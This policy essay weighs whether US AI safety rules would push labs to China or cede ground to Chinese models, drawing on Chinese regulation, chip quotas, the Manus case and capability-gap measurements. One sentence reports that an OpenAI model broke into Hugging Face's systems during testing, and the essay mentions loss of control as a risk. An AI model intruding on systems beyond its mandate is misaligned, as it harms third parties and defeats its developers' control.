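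It is less clear how strictly regulators apply the standard. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, casts doubt on whether companies rushing out new models will follow all of it. This is plausible for the burdensome rules on training data, which officials can check only from samples and records. But officials can test a chatbot's answers about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown by asking it.

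Political opposition at home could be a bigger problem for an American lab than the engineering work of censoring its model. When news of Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine leaked in 2018, employees protested and members of Congress demanded explanations. Google told the Senate the next year that it had ended the project. A lab that offered a censored model in China would probably face the same opposition.

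### Chinese duties compared with SB 53

| | Public chatbot in China | Frontier model under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Services for the mainland public that can influence opinion, whatever the company's size | Mainly developers above the law's computing and revenue thresholds |
| Main subject | Banned content, training data, users' rights | Catastrophic risks and how the developer handles them |
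| Timing | Assessment and filing before launch, and a new in-house assessment after important updates | Published framework, report by the time of release, later incident reports |
| Who checks | The provider, then provincial and national regulators | The developer, with the state attorney general as enforcer |
| Permission to launch | Yes, in practice | No |
| Penalty | Correction orders, suspension of the service, and fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

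The maximum fines in China and under SB 53 are similar, and a frontier lab could easily pay either. Suspension is the more serious threat in China, because the lab would lose all revenue from the service until officials let it resume. Under SB 53, a lab that disagrees with the state can keep selling its model while the attorney general takes it to court.

Chinese officials also have more discretion. A California court would have to decide whether a developer published its safety framework and followed it, whereas a Chinese regulator can decide that a model's answer harms the national image. A lab that wants its next filing approved has little reason to contest that decision.

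Moving to China would not lighten the burden of disclosure rules like SB 53 for a lab that served the Chinese public, because the lab would have to get permission instead of publishing disclosures. The MONITOR Act is closer to the Chinese system, since both would require approval before release, but they would differ in what the lab had to prove.

### Where China's rules are lighter

The 31 risks in the Chinese standard do not include helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking a power grid, or a model escaping its developer's control. Some dangerous answers might count as promoting terrorism or endangering people's health, but the standard does not require testing whether a model gives a would-be attacker real help. CSET concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

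The standard does include some technical security requirements. Providers must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and fix vulnerabilities in the software they use. They must also monitor attacks on the model and keep its training systems separate from the ones that serve users. These duties protect the model from outsiders, but they do not require the lab to find out whether the model itself is too dangerous to release.

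Chinese officials know about the larger risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for disregarding it.

A lab that objected specifically to tests for catastrophic harm would therefore face fewer of them under Chinese law. This is the strongest support for the relocation argument, and it would be stronger if Congress limited how fast capabilities can grow, because China has no such limits. But Beijing could add requirements quickly. The 2023 measures took effect about nine months after ChatGPT's release, and *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird covering late 2025, reported plans for new rules on human-like chatbots and guidelines on AI chips. A lab that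 moved for lighter rules would be relying on China to keep them light after the world's most capable models began running in Shanghai.

### Training in China and selling only abroad

The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption allows universities and companies to do research, and companies to use models internally. An American lab could therefore train a frontier model in Shanghai and sell it only in Europe and elsewhere in Asia without a generative-AI filing or the test for political content.

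This would make more sense than entering the Chinese market for a lab that wanted to escape regulation. The rules would also be lighter than SB 53 in one respect, because the Californian law covers some risks from models a developer uses only internally. The lab would still have to comply with SB 53 if it sold to Californians, and it would earn nothing from the Chinese public to make up for any American customers it lost.

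The exemption also leaves in place Chinese laws on cybersecurity, personal data and state intelligence, which apply to companies in China wherever their customers live. The lab would need Chinese permission for its chips, and might also need permission to take its technology out of China again. In 2020 China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business. The government could add the training methods behind a frontier model to the same list.

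The lab could instead keep its models abroad and serve Chinese users over the internet, but the 2023 measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. Regulators also seem to watch for indirect routes. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

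### Getting chips inside China

Even with an American licence, a company may not be able to bring advanced chips into China, because Beijing also restricts what companies may buy. In January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told not to let the chip in. Officials also told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. The government wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and it has raised security concerns about American hardware.

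Beijing relaxed this policy in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the combined total might stay below 200,000. *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that companies could use the chips only for training and had to run their finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity and had not given up on self-sufficiency.

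By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that they had to stay in Hong Kong and that the city cannot supply enough power to run them.

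Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, after selling $2.4 billion worth of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

An American lab in Shanghai would be in a worse position than Alibaba or ByteDance. The reported permissions went to Chinese companies, and Beijing would have to decide whether to give part of a scarce quota to a foreign competitor. Even the whole quota of 200,000 chips would be at most a tenth of the millions that Redwood Research thinks a frontier lab would have to move.

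If the rule on running finished models still applied, the lab would also have to adapt its software to Chinese chips before it could serve customers. DeepSeek's experience suggests that training on those chips would be even harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that it went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. A newly arrived American lab could expect similar pressure and would have less political support if it refused.

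### Chinese start-ups that left, and the Manus case

Some Chinese AI companies have moved abroad. Tabcut, a video-tool start-up from Hangzhou, moved to Singapore in 2024 after struggling to raise money at home. HeyGen, which makes AI video avatars, started in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles. Companies like these usually want foreign investors, foreign customers and access to American models and chips. China's filing rules can be another reason to leave, but it is hard to separate their effect from the other reasons.

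Manus is the best-known case, and it shows how far Beijing may pursue a company that leaves China. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After a $75 million funding round led by the American investor Benchmark in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let the company get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies.

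Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025. By then Manus was formally a Singaporean company and had no offices in China, but the Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly after the announcement. Meta insisted that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

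In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal on national security grounds. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It also told some users that it would delete anything they had created since the purchase, and gave them until 23 August to make copies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

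The founders have since taken back control of the company, which had left China to escape restrictions on its investors. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the company's ownership remains unsettled and that the Chinese internet group Tencent may become its largest shareholder.

The Manus case does not prove that Beijing could stop an American lab from returning to the US. Manus had Chinese founders and had developed its technology in China, which gave the authorities a stronger claim and people to pressure. The founders of an American lab would mostly be foreign citizens, and the lab would bring its core technology with it. This difference would shrink as the lab trained new models in Shanghai with Chinese engineers.

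In another way, an American lab would be more exposed than Manus was. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude and Qwen, yet Beijing still considered it too important to sell to Meta. A lab that trained one of the world's best models in China would matter far more. If it later wanted to sell to an American company or move its research back to California, Chinese officials could use the same powers against it while it still had offices, servers and staff in China.

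### Travel limits on AI staff

Since early 2026, China has also required some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), citing the same report, notes that the requirement is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff.

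New national rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving China if they are suspected of breaking export or technology-trade rules in a way that might put Chinese industry or technology at risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) adds that people who break the law abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP, the article's source, that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

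RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, reports that the new rules also apply to Chinese citizens at foreign companies, which would include American ones, although it is not yet clear how officials will enforce them. Foreign staff have somewhat more protection, since the rules concern citizens. But a 2012 law already lets China stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case, or if a court orders them to stay because of an unresolved civil case.

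These limits would make it harder for a lab to recruit. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that ambitious Chinese researchers may now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Those who leave will be reluctant to come back for a job in Shanghai. Foreign researchers would have to consider whether a dispute between the lab and the government could prevent them from leaving China. The lab would also lose the option of moving researchers abroad, as Microsoft did from Beijing to Vancouver. If officials considered a Chinese engineer's work sensitive, she might need the government's permission even to visit colleagues in San Francisco.

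## What it means to cede ground to Chinese labs

Politicians who warn that safety rules would cede ground to China rarely say what kind of ground the United States would lose. It could be any of these:

- capability, which depends on whose best model is stronger;
- customers, meaning the people and businesses that use each country's models;
- application, or how far each country puts AI to work in its industry and armed forces.

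A rule can affect one of these without affecting the others. If Congress limited how fast capabilities may grow, the labs would develop them more slowly but could keep selling their existing models. If a regulator delayed a public release, the lab could go on training its next model while its customers looked for alternatives. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off customers' access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, but it did not make the model weaker. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic mainly affects application, because it can keep a strong American model out of defence work.

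China can also lead in using AI while its best models trail America's. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, although the best American models are still slightly ahead. Robot installations are only a rough guide to how widely a country uses frontier AI, but they show that a country can automate its factories without having the strongest models. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, the United States could lose customers even if it keeps the best models.

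Over several years the differences blur. Sales pay for chips and training, so a lab that loses enough customers may eventually lose capability too.

### The premises of the argument

For a safety rule to cede ground to China, four things would have to be true:

1. The rule slows American labs.
2. It slows Chinese labs less.
3. The American lead is small enough for the difference to matter.
4. Lost ground is hard to regain, or being second is very costly.

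The first premise is far more plausible for a ban on large training runs than for a duty to publish a safety framework.

The second premise is plausible for most American laws, because they bind Chinese companies only if they do business in the United States, and China does not require tests for catastrophic harm. The premise would fail if the United States and China agreed on a common limit. It would also be weaker if Chinese labs relied so heavily on American progress that slowing American labs slowed them too.

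The argument depends on the size of the US lead. A three-month delay would hardly matter to a country two years ahead, but it would use up most of a four-month lead. Anyone who thinks China has already caught up cannot also say that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, and would have to argue instead that regulation would put it behind.

The last premise, that a lost lead is hard to regain, is important to the argument but has limited evidence behind it. Companies often lose the lead in AI and regain it. On the research organisation Epoch AI's index, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back between December 2024 and April 2025. Countries might find it harder to recover. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow, and a country a few months ahead in cyberattack capability could do lasting damage. Businesses that have built their software around a Chinese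 model may also be slow to switch back.

### How its supporters put it

President Trump has warned against falling behind China while accepting that some AI rules are necessary. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that Trump was considering controls in response but wanted to balance them against staying ahead of China.

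Trump was more dismissive on 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but gave no details, and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat.

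The fourth premise is, in short, "Whoever wins AI wins". Senator Jim Banks gave a fuller version at a hearing in June. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading nation will set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power". If he is right, even a small chance of coming second would be a serious drawback of regulation. But the argument depends on the race having a finish, or at least a point after which the loser can't catch up, and neither speaker said where that point was.

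David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, stated the second premise most clearly. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote on X that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". That is a fair question about any rule that binds only one side. But "hamstrung" was a strong word for this order, whose main requirement for frontier labs was to report large training runs and safety test results to the government.

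Advocates of light-touch regulation worry more about innovation in general. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill from the new Congress would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance for rules that address "core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". Like Trump and Johnson, he does not oppose every rule. These advocates disagree with people who want stronger laws mostly about how much regulation the US can adopt without losing its lead, so the size of that lead matters.

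### How to express the gap in months

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

Suppose the best Chinese model on 1 December scores 150, and an American model first passed that score on 1 June. The gap is six months. If no better Chinese model has appeared by 1 January, the gap grows to seven months, even if American labs have released nothing new. A new Chinese model can then cut the gap sharply, so an estimate made the day after a Chinese launch will usually be smaller than one made the day before.

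Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April, so the gap had grown to about eight months.

Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average eight points behind. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is roughly seven months of progress.

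Epoch AI's own figure for the same period is four months, which is lower because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months. The same data can therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on what counts as catching up.

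In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to measure the gap by fitting a smooth trend line to each country's results and taking the distance between the lines. Comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it overstates or understates the gap. A trend line avoids this but can hide a sudden jump by one model.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the January 2025 shock

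On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such models only four months earlier. DeepSeek said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, and it let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek's app topped the American App Store. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026), the launch erased roughly $600 billion from Nvidia's market value.

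R1 showed that a Chinese lab could reproduce a new American technique within months, despite export controls on the best chips. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o1, which was a month older and scores 143.

The reaction to its cost was less well founded. DeepSeek was widely reported to have built the model for less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, and covered only V3's final training run at an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek said there that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the cost of buying the computers and paying the staff, so it was not comparable to an American lab's whole budget. Investors had feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, but Nvidia's shares reached a new record that summer.

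Later that year the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed the best American models in performance, cost and security. By November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken DeepSeek's models. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models, and saw it as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry.

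### Where DeepSeek V4 ranks

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. TechCrunch's *DeepSeek previews new AI model that ‘closes the gap’ with frontier models* quotes the company as saying that its development trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about level with two-month-old American models. But CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months, placing V4 near GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

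The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI's scores for V4 and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before it, include these:

| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
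| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

V4 comes close in the top three rows, which are well-known public tests. It is far behind in the bottom three, for which DeepSeek did not report results. The tasks in PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. Epoch AI has noticed the same pattern in open models generally and thinks their developers may work harder at improving scores on public benchmarks.

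To combine the results, CAISI treats the models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI chooses the values that best fit all the results, weights five subject areas equally, and puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

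Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral party. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors. Cyber skills tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also support a gap of several months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that they placed V4 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then about eight and five months old.

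The table also shows why a gap expressed as a percentage can mislead. The Next Web reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. V4 and GPT-5.5 are three percentage points apart in competition mathematics and 34 apart on PortBench. When the best models score nearly 100% on a test, a better model has little room to score higher.

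### GLM, Kimi and Qwen

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said that its coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released, but that overall it was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

GLM-5.2 did better on cyber tasks. Clark reports that on UK AISI's 70 tests of narrow skills, its performance was closest to that of Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The institute put the gap for recent open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack.

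Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the best evidence yet that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a company that ranks models. K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, at 40% lower cost. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came out only about a month after Fable 5, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that it had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

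A week later, the American and British testing institutes published a less flattering assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which K3 performed well below the most capable American models. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for those models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

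These results are compatible with the Arena rankings. Arena's front-end test covers building the visible part of a website, which a model can do very well without being able to plan a long attack on a network. The institutes' assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so it does not show that K3 was equally far behind in other work. The cyber result probably matters more to a legislator worried about national security, while a business choosing a model to build its website has more reason to look at Arena.

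Alibaba makes a stronger claim for its Qwen3.8 Max Preview, which it considers second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV. There is good reason to discount that claim until outsiders have tested the model thoroughly, because V4 and GLM-5.2 both did worse in CAISI's tests than their developers reported.

### Unreleased models and the cost of a task

Comparisons of public models leave out the models that labs haven't released. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Kimi scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index, which suggests a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic was already running a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot, according to the post, probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. Accounting for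 this raises the estimate to about six months.

The adjustment is rough because it relies on a guess about when Moonshot finished K2.6. Its direction is probably right, since Epoch AI also warns that American labs hold back some of their best models, so its figures may understate the gap. Unreleased models matter for capability, especially if a lab uses them to speed up its own research, but they don't help customers, who can't buy them.

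Customers also care about price, and Chinese labs do much better on this measure. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. It measured the total cost of each task that both models solved, because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs many words to reach an answer. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A company that needs a model of about this strength would have little reason to care that GPT-5.5 was far better.

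### The gap in late 2026

American labs have released stronger models since the July tests, so a Chinese model that was a month behind then may be further behind now. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. The nine-month figure is a possible future gap, not a measurement like CAISI's.

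| Chinese model | Who compared it, and on what | Approximate gap at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek, its own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subject areas | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall capability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI, narrow cyber skills | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, overall ranking | 1 month |
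| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, cyber attacks | No figure in months, but well behind |

As of December 2026, the best public Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind the best public American ones in general capability. The gap is smaller for some everyday coding and larger for long, difficult tasks. A lead of this size supports the third premise for a rule that would delay American labs by half a year, but supports it much less for a rule that would delay them by a week or two.

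## How much safety rules slow a lab, measured against the American lead

A safety rule can shorten the American lead of four to nine months by taking money that a lab would otherwise spend on training, or by making the lab wait. The rules now in force mostly cost money, and they probably shorten the lead by days. A rule that stopped training could shorten it by months.

### What testing costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety regulation, estimated what laws like SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost a frontier lab. His example was testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking infrastructure or helping to build biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and he put their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for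 a large company because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add a thousandth or less to that cost.

People who work at AI labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for the outside audits and chip-location technology he expected safety advocates to ask for next, which brought his total to 1–2%.

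The estimate is rough and depends heavily on the price of a training run. If a run cost $5 billion, $25 million would be 0.5% of it, and the same tenfold allowance would bring the total to 5%. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, a different kind of law, gives a somewhat higher share. It put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. A frontier lab would probably pay a smaller share, because a safety framework for a model that costs 100 times as much does not take 100 times as long to write, so 10% is a reasonable pessimistic case.

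### Converting the cost into days

Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, a lab with a fixed budget has to train with about 2% less compute, which reduces the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold (10 / 1.02).

AI compute grows by multiplication, so each tenfold increase takes roughly the same time. If a tenfold increase is worth T days, a rule that raises costs by a fraction c loses

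days lost = T × log(1 + c) / log(10)

For a 2% cost, log(1.02) / log(10) is about 0.9%, which is three days of one year or six days of two.

| Added training cost | What remains of a tenfold lead | Days lost if tenfold compute is worth one year | Days lost if it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 | 3 |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 | 6 |
| 5% | 9.5-fold | 8 | 15 |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 | 30 |

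Recent growth rates suggest that the two-year column is closer to the truth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 and 2.1 years respectively, so a 2% cost would set a lab back five to seven days.

The compute advantage should put American models one to two years ahead, but the measured gap is much smaller. One reason is that the top labs use little of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out, so national totals are a poor guide to the size of any one lab's training runs. Alexander also thinks that most advances in one country soon reach the other. It is therefore safer to compare the lost days with the measured gap. Six days would be about 5% of a four-month lead, and a month, the pessimistic case, would be a quarter.

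### Can a lab keep safety work separate?

Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's points but thinks the overhead is small only if a lab can keep safety work strictly separate from everything else. He doubts that any organisation can, because evaluators need researchers' time and researchers have to wait for approvals. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He believes it slows the business by far more than that, though he grants that it may prevent enough harm to be worth the slowdown.

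Alexander's 1% already includes an allowance for staff and delay, so the two writers mainly disagree about how large the allowance should be. Neither has measured it. Krishnan's Facebook example shows that direct spending can understate a cost, but not by how much.

His objection does change the calculation, though, because adding a fixed percentage to training costs shrinks the compute lead only once, while friction that slows a lab's research shrinks the lead every year. A lab that works 2.5% more slowly loses nine days a year, and one that works 10% more slowly loses 36. At 10%, a lead of four to nine months would last 3 to 7.5 years if Chinese labs kept their pace.

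How much a safety rule slows a lab depends on what it requires. A company can publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers without involving its research teams much, but testing models during development is harder to separate from their work. Safety work can also take staff away from making models more capable, as Anthropic's recent voluntary measures show. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. No American law in force requires anything like this.

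So far there is no sign that the lighter laws have slowed the labs. In November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic might have gone faster without SB 53, but any slowdown the law caused was small compared with that speed-up.

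Krishnan also worries that more compliance would put off the brilliant 22-year-olds whom labs want to hire, but it may attract some recruits too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors often took more interest in the practice once candidates told them this. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he has an incentive to believe it.

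Alexander's estimate covers only rules on frontier developers. He agrees that other AI laws could do more damage, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As passed, it required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for important decisions to assess their systems for discrimination every year. That burden would fall on thousands of small organisations and could deter them from using AI at all. He considers this more dangerous than a small increase in training costs, because China's strategy relies on adopting AI faster than America does.

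### A 90-day approval period

None of these percentages include the delay from a rule that makes a lab wait. Suppose a law gives a regulator 90 days to approve each new frontier model before release, and Chinese labs continue at their current pace.

If the lab is allowed to keep training while a model is under review, it starts its next model on the day it submits the current one. Every model then reaches the public three months late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. The lead in public models shrinks from 4–9 months to 1–6 months and stays there, while the lead in internal capability does not change.

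If the lab must stop training until it gets approval, each review postpones all the later models. The first model comes out three months late, the second six and the third nine.

| American lead in public models | Training continues during review | Training stops during review |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 4 to 9 months | 4 to 9 months |
| After the first approval | 1 to 6 months | 1 to 6 months |
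| After the second approval | 1 to 6 months | From 2 months behind to 3 months ahead |
| After the third approval | 1 to 6 months | From 5 months behind to level |

A law might instead let the lab keep training but forbid it to use the new model for its own research until the review ends. The loss would then depend on how much the new model speeds up that research. If the model made research 20% faster, the lab would spend a 90-day review on work that would have taken 75 days with the model, and would lose 15 days per model. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the research.

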